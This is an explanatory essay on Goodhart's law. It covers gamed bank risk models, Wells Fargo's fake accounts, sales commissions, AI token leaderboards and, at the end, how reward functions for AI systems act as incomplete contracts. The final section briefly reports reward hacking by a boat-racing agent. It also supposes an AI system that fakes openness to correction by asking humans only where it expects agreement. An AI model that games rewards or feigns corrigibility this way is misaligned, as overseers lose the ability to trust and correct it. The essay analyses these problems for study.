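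This is a serious objection, but a bank that games a fixed weight still has 8 of capital for every 100 of risky loans, while a bank that understates its risk may have much less. In Germany, loans under the new rules lost at least as much as those under fixed weights, and banks held less capital to absorb the losses. Behn and colleagues found that the banks using models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and especially to firms they rated as safe. The reform was intended to do this, but these were also the firms whose risk the banks understated most. Behn and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of the extra lending against the loss of safety, so their results do not show which system was better overall.

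In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, agreed to keep the models but limit how much banks could gain from them. Its output floor stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weight is 100%, the floor requires 5.8 of capital per 100 lent, which is close to the 6.1 that the safest group of German loans needed and three times what the banks' own estimates required.

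However, the floor applies to the whole bank rather than to each loan. A bank with equal amounts in each of the four German groups would need 6.5 per 100 by its own estimates, which is above the floor, although actual defaults implied a need for 9.4. A bank with very low estimates overall would fall below the floor, but one that understates some risks can pass if it has enough high-weight loans to make up the total.

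The leverage ratio ignores risk weights. The international minimum is capital equal to 3% of assets and off-balance-sheet commitments, so a bank cannot lower the requirement by classifying a loan as safe. If this were the only rule, it would bring back the problem with fixed weights, because a government bond and a loan of the same size to a failing restaurant would need the same capital. When it is used alongside risk-weighted requirements, a bank must meet whichever rule demands more capital, so the leverage ratio matters mainly for banks with very low risk weights.

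The EU began applying the output floor at 50% in January 2025 and is due to raise it to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. The same month, the UK's regulator postponed its version until January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The United States already had a stricter floor, because a 2010 law stops large banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement. American regulators proposed in 2023 to stop using banks' internal models for credit risk, but banks objected strongly, and the regulators had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025. All three jurisdictions also apply a leverage ratio. In November 2025 the American regulators relaxed an extra leverage requirement for the largest banks, partly because it discouraged them from holding and trading safe government bonds.

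## Sales quotas at Wells Fargo and AI-use rankings at technology companies

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, used the number of products each customer held, such as checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards, as a proxy. The bank chose this measure itself, whereas regulators impose capital requirements. Selling more products to an existing customer is known as cross-selling.

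As long as customers decide for themselves, the number of products they hold is a reasonable sign of a good relationship with the bank. Someone whose checking account has given no trouble may come back for a savings account and later a mortgage, while an unhappy customer goes elsewhere. A customer who uses several products also usually earns the bank more. But if staff start choosing products for customers, the number becomes useless as a sign of a good relationship.

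The fullest account of how this happened is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The bank's independent directors produced it with the law firm Shearman & Sterling after 100 interviews and a search of 35 million documents. The directors were investigating their own company, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run its branch business, declined an interview on her lawyers' advice. But the directors blamed the bank's sales model, not just dishonest staff, and admitted some failings of their own.

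### From a sign of loyalty to a daily quota

Richard Kovacevich had promoted cross-selling at Norwest and brought the practice to Wells Fargo when the two banks merged in 1998. Wells Fargo had not measured it systematically before. Under the new model, branches generally had to sell many more products each year than the year before. Executives divided the total among regions and branches, and bankers had daily goals for the number of products they sold. Executives privately called the sales plans "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

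Managers regularly received rankings of regions and districts by performance. Every January, a campaign called "Jump into January" raised the daily targets. Bankers listed friends and relatives they could sell to, and delayed opening accounts requested in December so that the accounts would count in the new year.

The bonuses were modest. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. But bankers who missed the goals also risked a poor review, humiliation in front of colleagues or even dismissal. The law firm Shearman & Sterling read the files on 1,341 employees who had been dismissed or had resigned, and found that they often blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses. Employees may have blamed pressure to avoid looking greedy, and the lawyers had not chosen the files at random, but other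 evidence also suggested that pressure mattered more than bonuses. Reducing the bonuses was the simplest remedy in theory, but it would have left most of the incentive in place because employees were mainly afraid of losing their jobs.

The goals also ratcheted upwards, as they had in Soviet factories. Each year's goal was based on the previous year's sales, which regional managers complained included many accounts nobody used. A region that had padded its figures had to open just as many useless accounts to match them, and more to show growth.

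### What the staff did

The mildest response was to sell people accounts they did not need. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. According to the *Consent Order* (2016) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, other employees, without asking the customer, opened deposit accounts, applied for credit cards, and ordered debit cards and chose PINs for them. They also signed customers up for online banking with email addresses that belonged to someone else.

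After misconduct rose in 2002, Wells Fargo began tracking the share of new accounts into which customers paid more than a trivial sum. This funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, correctly showing that the quality of sales was getting worse. The rate was a useful audit measure, but managers also attached rewards to it. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if the rate fell below 85%, and bankers might not get credit for opening an account unless it received a deposit.

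Some bankers therefore moved money from a customer's existing account into a new one, often without permission, for long enough to earn the credit. Others briefly deposited their own money. The bank called this "simulated funding". Staff also gamed the bank's customer survey by entering false phone numbers for customers who might give a poor score. At one branch, this led to the deletion of at least 192 customers' numbers.

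The funding rate recovered after 2012 and was above 95% by 2016. Increased faking probably does not explain the recovery, because the number of accounts with suspicious deposits fell steadily from late 2013 to July 2015, when the data end. By then the bank had lowered its sales goals somewhat and was looking harder for misconduct, after the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its branches in 2013.

In September 2016, Wells Fargo settled for $185 million in penalties: $100 million to the CFPB, $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and $50 million to the city of Los Angeles, according to the CFPB (2016). The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings. It had dismissed roughly 5,300 employees for improper sales since January 2011.

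The number of fake accounts opened at Wells Fargo is uncertain and may be well below the two million often cited. That figure comes from the bank's analysis of May 2011 to July 2015, which identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that "may not have been authorized". The CFPB itself found that staff had opened "hundreds of thousands" of deposit accounts and applied for "tens of thousands" of credit cards without consent.

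Senior executives had known for years that the bank was dismissing about 1% of its branch staff each year for such misconduct. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only people who had been caught, and over several years the dismissals added up to a much larger share of the workforce.

### Why the false accounts earned so little

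The bank's analysis found that about 85,000 of the suspect deposit accounts had incurred roughly $2 million in fees, and about 14,000 of the card accounts had incurred $403,145. The fees averaged just over a dollar across all 2.1 million suspect accounts and applications. An empty account gives a bank nothing to lend, and Wells Fargo generally closed such accounts automatically after 60 to 90 days. It could usually collect a fee only if the customer had linked another account to cover overdrafts. The bank also paid to open the accounts and paid any bonuses that staff earned on them.

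The false accounts barely raised Wells Fargo's published cross-selling figure, which in late 2013 was 6.16 products per customer. Consultants for the bank's directors recalculated the figure for each quarter, leaving out accounts that had never received money, accounts with suspicious deposits and credit cards that may have been unauthorised. These exclusions never lowered it by more than 0.04.

The published cross-selling figure counted products that customers held, while bankers earned credit for products they sold. An account that closed after two months had already counted towards a banker's daily goal, but it soon dropped out of the published figure. The bank was using daily sales as a proxy for products held, and products held as a proxy for a good customer relationship. False accounts mainly weakened the link between sales and products held. The published figure may still have made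 the bank look better than it was, because the recalculation kept accounts that customers had agreed to under pressure and put money into.

Matthew Raphaelson, who was responsible for the sales goals, thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. This might have made financial sense for the bank if a poor account cost little and a good one brought in years of business. But it did not account for the effect on customers of having their personal details misused, or the damage to the bank if they found out. Until 2015, many people at the bank believed that the practices had not harmed customers, because they counted only financial losses, such as fees, as harm.

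Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals in its branches on 1 October 2016 and began to base bonuses on customer service. It also started emailing customers soon after an account was opened to check that they had authorised it. This check works only if the bank has the customer's own email address on file.

In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which Banking Dive puts at $1.95 trillion in assets. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the limit on 3 June 2025, after the bank had improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its enforcement action in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that this left the bank with no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years.

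### The cost of an ordinary commission

Sales pay can be expensive even without forgery. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading seller of business software that paid accelerating commissions, meaning that a salesperson's commission rate rose with their total sales for the period. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), a commentary by a writer who had worked in the industry, describes such plans as standard there. Larkin's data covered nearly 8,000 deals, worth about $350,000 on average, made by 412 salespeople over seven years.

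Suppose a salesperson earns 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. She has already sold $1 million this quarter, and a customer plans to sign a $400,000 contract early in the next one. If she waits, the contract will count towards the first $1 million of the new quarter and earn her $20,000. If she offers it for $300,000 to a customer who signs now, she earns $30,000. She gains $10,000, while the company loses $100,000 in revenue and pays her the extra $10,000 as well. (These numbers are invented.)

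For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. Salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when closing the deal paid them more. He estimates that this cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue. His checks ruled out the possibility that the company was deliberately charging some customers less.

A reader who claimed 25 years in the industry replied to Kwak that executives anxious about quarterly results mainly caused such discounts. That pressure is probably real, but it alone would not explain why prices also depended on what the individual salesperson stood to earn.

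The estimate covers only the cost of mistimed and discounted deals. The company may have recovered more than that if the commissions made people work harder. Kwak reports Larkin's suggestion that such plans attract overconfident salespeople, who work harder than their real chances of a high commission justify. Kwak also thinks experienced salespeople would see any new plan as a pay cut, so changing the scheme might cost a company more than keeping it.

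Other research suggests that how pay is structured matters as well as how much is paid. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* compared three ways of paying people to make words from anagrams in a laboratory experiment. People who were paid for reaching a target falsely claimed more words than those who earned a fixed sum per word or competed for a prize, but they were no more productive. A threshold effect would produce this pattern.

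Targets can also affect the managers who supervise sales staff. Benson's draft paper *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior?* (2013) used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own quotas. These managers had a personal reason to keep poor performers and lower those employees' quotas. Benson estimated that this incentive explained 13 to 15% of such decisions.

Paying a bonus in advance and taking it back from people who miss the target does not seem to help either. Some behavioural economists had expected this to motivate people more, because people dislike losing money they already have. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) reports a trial at 294 car dealerships that found strong signs of harm, although the estimates were somewhat imprecise. The paper also shows that one possible reason for the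 harm was a greater incentive to game the scheme.

### When managers forget what the measure is for

Larkin's salespeople presumably knew that a heavily discounted deal was bad for the company. Accounting researchers have studied a different problem, *surrogation*, in which managers lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for. For example, a manager whose job is to keep customers happy may come to think of the satisfaction score as satisfaction itself, and see nothing wrong with a change that raises the score but annoys customers.

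Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in translation*, tested for surrogation in two experiments on how managers use measures of a company's strategy. Managers still favoured a measure after the researchers removed the incentive tied to it, and even when maximising it would have cost them money, so pay was not their only reason for favouring it. The tendency was weaker when their pay had depended on several measures of the same strategy instead of one.

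That last result gives some support to using several measures, despite Ridgway's warning about them. The result and the warning can both be right, because a manager with three satisfaction scores may remember that none of them is satisfaction itself and still not know which to put first. The same researchers later found less surrogation among managers who had helped to choose the strategy, though just discussing it was not enough. Other experiments found that people can surrogate on a measure just because they were given it, even if it has no special weight in their pay. These experiments isolate the effect well, but they do not show how strong it is in a real company, where managers see customers as well as scores.

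Tayler and Michael Harris later used Wells Fargo as an example of surrogation, arguing that the bank had replaced its strategy of building long-term relationships with its cross-selling figure. Emails in Wells Fargo's investigation make this argument only partly convincing. In 2004 Tolstedt wrote to Stumpf that rewarding bankers for "sales per day alone" was "asking for trouble", and that relying on one metric would produce empty accounts of little value. Raphaelson's willingness to defend accepting ten poor accounts to get one good one shows that he could also tell them apart. Both seem to have understood the difference between sales and valuable accounts, but been unwilling to risk lower sales. Surrogation may better describe the managers whose only objective was to meet the scorecard.

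### Counting tokens

In 2026, technology companies were measuring how much their staff used AI, usually in tokens, the words or pieces of words that an AI model reads or writes. Managers wanted staff to become more productive with AI, and token use was easy to measure. But tokens are a cost of the work, not a result of it, so rewarding people for using them is like rewarding a Soviet clothing factory for using expensive cloth.

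Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal rankings. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, relaying a Financial Times report, describes staff raising their totals by using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents, on unnecessary tasks. Amazon said the figures did not count in performance reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times that managers were looking at them.

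The two Amazon measures probably have different effects. A developer can meet a weekly-use target with one short session and gains nothing by wasting tokens after that. A ranking by tokens always gives developers a reason to use more, and an agent can use a large number while the developer does something else.

At Meta, an employee used company data to build a ranking called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 staff and listed the 250 heaviest users. It recorded 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. Gergely calculated in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, a newsletter for software engineers, that these tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though he assumed that Meta paid much less. The token count includes useful work, and nobody has published an estimate of how much was waste.

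Meta took the ranking down after the technology news site The Information reported on it. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, Fortune, May 2026) does not mention Amazon doing the same.

Most of the evidence of waste comes from a few employees who spoke anonymously. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that the heaviest users were producing throwaway work. At Microsoft, which also had a ranking, one engineer admitted to asking an AI system questions the documentation already answered and to having it build features they never meant to use. The engineer had no interest in winning, but was new to the company and afraid of seeming to use too little AI.

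An engineer at Salesforce described a tool that showed staff a minimum expected spend, recently $100 on one AI coding product and $70 on another. Staff could also see what their colleagues spent, and many aimed to spend slightly more than the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even if no manager raises the target. Such accounts make it credible that people were gaming the figures but, unlike Larkin's sales records, they can't be used to measure how common it was.

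Defenders of the rankings argue that people need a push to try something new. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Amazon's situation did not sound healthy, but that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Even if that is accurate, a very good engineer's productive use of tokens doesn't show that heavy use makes someone a good engineer. Companies like Meta and Amazon have also invested heavily in AI, which gives them another reason to welcome high usage.

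The best example in favour of token rankings is Shopify, an online-shopping company that built one in 2025, when many developers were still trying out AI tools. Gergely thinks it worked well as early encouragement to use them. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, looked into what the heaviest users were doing, so anyone who used tokens for show risked having to explain it. Shopify later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition and added a control that can cut off someone's access if their spending suddenly jumps. Thawar also found cost per token more interesting than total spending, because the people using expensive tokens were doing in-depth work. Cost per token could be a better measure as long as nobody is rewarded for it, since developers could raise theirs by choosing a more expensive model.

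## What the cases share and where they differ

In all six cases, someone attached rewards or penalties to a number, and people improved the number partly through real work and partly by other means. The mix varied greatly between cases.

| Case | Goal | Proxy | What the proxy left out | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet planning | Goods the country could use | Output as a percentage of the plan | Usefulness, quality, future capacity | Unsuitable goods, hidden capacity, padded reports |
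| English hospitals | Prompt, effective care | Share of patients and calls dealt with inside a time limit | Clinical quality, follow-up care | Faster treatment, but also altered times and lists |
| American schools | Well-educated pupils | Exam pass rates | Untested skills and subjects | More teaching of tested skills, exclusion of weak pupils, some cheating |
| Car emissions | Clean cars on the road | Emissions in a fixed laboratory test | Ordinary driving | Somewhat cleaner cars, specially prepared test cars, Volkswagen's software |
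| Bank risk models | Banks that can survive losses | Each bank's own predictions of default | Doubts that lenders kept out of the models | Understated risk |
| Company targets (Wells Fargo) | Lasting customer relationships | Products sold per day | Whether customers wanted them | Unwanted and unauthorised accounts |

The next table gives the aftermath of each case.

| Case | How the distortion came to light | Repair | Best estimate of the net effect |
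|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet planning | Émigré interviews, archives, checks against physical output | Bonuses for accurate forecasts | Probably harmful, but hard to separate from the effects of shortage |
| English hospitals | Spikes in recorded times, spot-checks, patient surveys | End of star ratings; proposals for independent audit | Shorter waits and probably fewer deaths, with serious harm in places |
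| American schools | Unrewarded tests, answer patterns, supervised retests | Weaker federal sanctions | Better maths for younger pupils, no detectable gain in reading, mixed effects in later life |
| Car emissions | Drivers' fuel records, portable meters | New laboratory test, road test for NOx, fuel meters in cars | About two-fifths of the official CO2 improvement was real; Volkswagen's diesels far exceeded NOx limits |
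| Bank risk models | Comparison of predicted and actual defaults | Output floor and leverage ratio | Too little capital for the risk; no estimate that includes the benefits of extra lending |
| Company targets (Wells Fargo) | Internal records, a newspaper, regulators | Abolition of sales goals | Harmful to customers, with almost no revenue from the false accounts |

The estimates of net effect are more reliable for hospitals and schools than for the Soviet economy. Researchers could compare hospitals and schools with those in places where the policy was weaker or absent, but they had no comparable economy without output targets for the Soviet case.

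### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four variants.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose teaching quality and luck contribute equally to the variation in teachers' results, and both are normally distributed. A teacher who scores 2 points above average is likely to be about 1 point better than average. She is still a better choice than one who scores 1 point above, so the proxy exaggerates the gain without reversing it. No imperfect measure avoids this, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can allow for the expected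 error.

The *extremal* variant appears when strong selection leads to conditions unlike those in which the relationship between proxy and goal was observed. A simple formula may fit the ordinary range well but fail outside it, or the relationship itself may change past some point, as the link between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

In the *causal* variant, the principal's own intervention breaks the link. A company can use wind records to choose a site for a few windmills, but if it builds enough of them to alter the wind, the old records no longer apply. This can happen even if the company understood the original relationship perfectly.

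The *adversarial* variant involves other people with different goals. Some already have a motive to exploit a rule they know about. Others acquire one from the principal's incentives, a case that Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. Usually, the agent changes something that affects the measure but that the principal had treated as fixed, as carmakers did when they taped over the seams of test cars. An agent can also improve a measure by selection alone, as schools did when they kept weak pupils out of the count.

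All six cases are adversarial, and several involve other variants. The Soviet meat campaign was also extremal, because slaughtering more animals increases the supply of meat only until farms run down their herds. The school case has a causal element. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that training pupils in test-taking probably weakens the correlation between two different tests. The banks' predictions had a regressional element, because the bank that happened to underestimate a firm's risk could offer the cheapest loan. Value-at-risk limits could also fail causally, by forcing banks to sell at the same time. Token rankings look partly extremal, because a developer who tries an AI tool may learn something useful, but using hundreds of millions of tokens does not necessarily teach them more.

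Some of the evidence doesn't fit the scheme well. Soviet directors who feared a higher target the following year held output down, which is the opposite of pushing a proxy too far. Japanese carmakers made cars heavier to exploit the steps in a target, not a flaw in its measure. The assumption that plug-in hybrids ran mostly on electricity was probably wrong before any carmaker exploited it.

The boundaries between the variants are also uncertain. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats the causal variant as a generalisation of the regressional one. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to the original scheme, objects that regressional error is unavoidable and irrelevant to a law about unexpected failures. The main limitation for judging policy is that the variants describe how a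 measure loses accuracy, not whether anyone is worse off. The four-hour limit and Wells Fargo's sales goals were both adversarial cases, but they had opposite results for the people they were meant to serve.

### Why some targets did more good than harm

Six cases that differ in so many ways can't settle why some targets help and others harm. Contrasts within a case are more informative.

The harm a proxy does seems to depend less on how much of the goal it leaves out than on whether the measured work helps the unmeasured work or takes time from it. Reading helps science, but new eye appointments took time from follow-up appointments. The hospital that neglected those follow-ups also fits the explanation that proxies do more harm when they omit more of the goal, but two other cases do not. The four-hour limit did not measure the quality of treatment and probably still saved lives, while German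 banks distorted a prediction of default that was close to what regulators wanted to know.

Incentive strength doesn't explain the different outcomes well either. The Indian bonuses worked although they were small. English hospital managers and Soviet factory directors both had a great deal to lose, but the results were very different. In Texas, the threat of the lowest rating helped pupils, while pursuit of a higher rating harmed the weakest. English hospitals under more pressure admitted more patients and also removed more from their lists, as Baker's model predicts.

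Whether gaming the measure was easier than real improvement explains more of the difference between the cases. Changing an ambulance's recorded response time took almost no effort, and a Wells Fargo banker could open an account without finding a willing customer. Indian teachers' bonuses depended on independently run tests that required understanding, so teaching the subject was probably the easiest way to earn one. The Texan results fit too, because excluding pupils was probably enough to secure a good rating only for schools just short of one.

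Nobody measured in advance how hard the measures would be to game, and it would be circular to infer that gaming was easy from the fact that people did it. The difficulty also changes as people learn. The gap between laboratory and road emissions grew for more than a decade, which suggests that carmakers needed time to find all the ways the old test allowed them to lower measured emissions.

Audit measures prevented little distortion. Texas's state scores became inflated even though NAEP existed throughout that period. At Wells Fargo, the share of new accounts with money in them fell for seven years while the bank kept its sales goals. These figures could reveal a problem, but someone with authority over the target still had to act on them. Audit measures do help researchers establish afterwards what happened, so the most convincing evidence of a target's success or failure tends to come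 from cases where someone could check the results.

Whether maximising a proxy does harm also depends on the starting point. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two valuable things, happiness and beauty, that compete for limited resources. The best attainable total is about 6.6, with equal amounts of each. Maximising happiness alone yields about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than starting with 2 units of each but worse than starting with 3 of each. English waiting lists resembled the poorer starting point, because for decades patients had waited too long. Wells Fargo was probably closer to the richer one, because its customers already held about six products each.

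### What the repairs changed

Some reformers tried to make the measure cover more of the goal. Soviet planners used tonnes, items and roubles, and European regulators replaced one laboratory cycle with another, but each measure could be gamed in its own way. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call such a series of exploits and countermeasures a "proxy treadmill". They think it helps explain why regulations and animal signals become more elaborate over time.

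Other repairs weakened the incentive, which also reduced any useful effort it had produced. Wells Fargo had little to lose by abolishing its sales goals, but the gains in maths under No Child Left Behind are a reason to be more cautious about weakening incentives in schools.

Making gaming harder or less profitable looks like the best approach in principle, because it keeps the pressure for real improvement. The NOx road test did this, and the output floor for banks did so in part. The 1971 Soviet bonus formula depended on managers trusting planners not to raise later targets.

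Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people might exploit a measure before introducing it. Designers can then block the tricks they foresee, but a fix may create a new one, as the Kenyan penalty for missed exams did. Secrecy also makes a measure harder to game, but Manheim warns that it can make people think the measure is unfair.

New audit measures have had less effect than their accuracy warrants. For example, the European Commission proposed delaying the main correction for plug-in hybrids despite the evidence from fuel meters. Neth suggests optimising a proxy until outcomes start to get worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires much less information than measuring the whole goal, because the principal needs to know only the direction of change. Wells Fargo's executives had that information but continued to use their proxy. Neth recognises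 that institutions may have reasons to continue with a failing proxy.

### Is proxy failure inherent?

John and colleagues argue that the same mechanism operates wherever a system pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy, whether in a government, a market, an animal population or a brain. For pressure to push the proxy away from the goal, they say, the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be many ways to raise it that are partly independent of the goal.

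A proxy can distort behaviour without anyone intending it. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to the pouch. One observer counted 18 newborn Virginia opossums reaching a pouch with 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret the race as a test in which the mother uses speed as a proxy for health. Marsupials are born with exceptionally strong forearms, and an otherwise weak newborn that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one.

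In a press interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), the researchers say that this pressure doesn't necessarily make a measure useless. They say proxies fail less when whoever sets them is also under pressure. A company whose internal targets are badly wrong loses money and may go bankrupt. They therefore think the problem is worse in economies without markets.

The car industry shows the limits of this argument. Competition gave each carmaker more reason to game the emissions test, because its rivals were doing so. Markets punish a firm for missing its own goals but not for missing the public's. John and colleagues accept this, noting that profit can diverge from welfare when other people bear the costs.

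The journal published 20 commentaries with the article, and John and colleagues replied to them in a single response. The biologist Peter Nonacs argued that some apparent failures are not failures when judged against the right goal. A peahen that chooses a mate with a showy tail may have attractive sons, and that may be all her choice needs to achieve. John and colleagues answered that failure is always relative to a stated goal, and that a success at one level can be a failure at another. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test, since a critic can nearly always find a goal that a system fails to meet.

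Kapeller and colleagues, writing about academic publishing, objected that proxies can fail for reasons other than optimisation. In response, John and colleagues distinguished *open* failure, in which a proxy is poor for outside reasons, from *closed* failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it worse. The original plug-in hybrid assumption looks like an open failure and the taped-up test cars like a closed one. Relying more heavily on a proxy may still help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

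The psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols blamed goals rather than proxies. He argued that ideals such as justice and safety can never be fully achieved, and that Hanoi's count of dead rats was part of a colonial project so misguided that a better measure would not have justified it. John and colleagues agreed that some goals should be abandoned, but thought that an imperfect proxy can still bring people closer to a worthwhile goal.

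A mathematical result limits the claim more. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, higher scores go with worse results at the top of the range. Suppose most bankers overstate their sales by one or two accounts, but a few invent hundreds. Those few will then fill most of the top places in the sales ranking.

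Judging how badly a proxy fails therefore requires evidence about each case. John and colleagues say that their link between complexity and failure still needs rigorous testing, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the shared mechanism would look like. Their thesis is a good reason to look for distortion in any target, but it can't predict whether a particular target will do more harm than good.

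### Measurement against judgement

The historian Jerry Muller's *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) popularised the term "metric fixation" for an emphasis on chosen measures so excessive that hitting the number becomes the goal. John and colleagues cite his observation that proxies draw time and resources "away from doing and towards documenting", and can lead to rapid growth in administrative staff. They add that micromanaged teachers and doctors may lose the time and the will to do the parts of their jobs that are hard to measure. Few of the net-effect estimates in the six cases include these harms, so they may make the targets look better than they were.

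Defenders of measurement ask what people would have done without it. England's slowest ambulance services, for example, were late for most urgent calls before their target carried serious penalties. Defenders also often argue that personal judgement is itself unjust, and harder to check than a number. Manheim credits the wider use of metrics with improvements in medicine, public safety, education and business. John and colleagues point to medicines, which have become far safer since the days when sellers offered arsenic as a universal cure, although companies repeatedly got around the rules.

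One commentator, Szocik, argued that quotas for women and minorities often benefit an unrepresentative few and can create an illusion of success. John and colleagues accepted that quotas are not enough, but thought the evidence strongly suggested that they help. A fair assessment would compare quotas with how institutions chose people before, not with an ideal process.

Critics and defenders of targets disagree partly about what to compare the results with. Neth distinguishes loss relative to the best attainable outcome from loss relative to the status quo. In the happiness and beauty example, the world that starts with 2 units of each ends about 2.4 units below the best attainable total but 0.25 units above its starting total. Critics tend to emphasise the first comparison and defenders the second, so both can be right about the same target.

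Policymakers also rarely have to choose between numbers and pure discretion. Scotland measured waiting times too, but it did not publish results and threaten managers as England did. England's better performance therefore supports attaching consequences to a measure, at least where waits are long, but provides little evidence about measurement alone. This is harder for Muller's side to explain than a general benefit from collecting data would be.

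Both sides also rely on a skewed record. Manheim writes that the success of metrics led in part to "highly publicized failures" as their use spread. Inquiries and newspapers investigate scandals and seldom examine targets that people met honestly. Volkswagen, Stafford Hospital and Wells Fargo are well-known cases because something went badly wrong. Researchers began the field experiments in India, Kenya and China without knowing how they would turn out, and the results are more varied.

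Undetected gaming creates a bias in the other direction, because it looks like success, as Volkswagen's did until the road tests. The known cases therefore can't show what share of targets do harm. Estimating that would require a sample of targets chosen before anyone knew their results, with an independent check on each.

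## Formal results on AI systems that optimise a proxy

Developers train many AI systems using a reward, a number that a program assigns to the system's actions. The system tries different actions, and training adjusts its internal settings to make high-reward actions more likely. The system receives no payment, and training uses the reward only to make these adjustments.

For some tasks, such as a video game with a score, developers can write the reward by hand. They can't write a formula for a helpful answer, so they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model to predict those choices, and train the system on the model's scores. In the usual version, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, and an answer that scores 2 points more than another has a predicted 88% chance of being chosen. The reward model is therefore a proxy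 for people's judgements, which are themselves a proxy for what people need.

Since about 2018, theorists have tried to work out how far an AI system can raise a proxy score before it does worse on the intended goal. The answer depends heavily on what is wrong with the proxy.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall short because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Reward designers face similar difficulties. OpenAI once trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield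 conclude that such mistakes are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

An AI system trained on a reward that differs from what its designer wants can be at odds with the designer in much the same way as an employee can be with an employer. This can happen even though the system has only the objective its designer chose, while an employee has interests of their own.

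One idea carried over from economics to AI is Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken rewards for measured work that competes with unmeasured work. For example, a developer can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but not for letting other drivers merge, so it may be best to weaken the reward for speed.

This advice needs adapting for AI, because halving every reward has no effect on a system that simply maximises the total. The same behaviour still scores highest, and only the weight of speed relative to other rewards matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also relied on teachers doing some unmeasured work without extra pay. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the behaviour a language model learns from human writing before developers train it on a reward. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from that behaviour, and with such a penalty, a weaker reward preserves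 more of it.

Another result is that if a contract can't cover the agent's most important decisions, it may be best to sell the agent the business, so that the agent bears all the consequences. The equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the designer's true goal, which designers can't do. They could come closer by rewarding it for broader outcomes. For example, a social network could reward its photo-tagging system partly for the size of the network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. These measures are still proxies, but a system that tagged people offensively would probably do worse on all of them.

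Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more tentative about systems capable of resisting their designers. In one economic model, an agent has less reason to gather information if the principal knows enough to overrule it, so closer supervision could make a system less informed. Models of job applicants suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might signal that its objective is close to the designer's, since such a system loses less when corrected. A system could fake this signal by asking only about decisions where it expects the human to agree. Finally, changing a contract usually means compensating the agent for giving up the old one, so designers may need to choose a first reward that is easy to replace.

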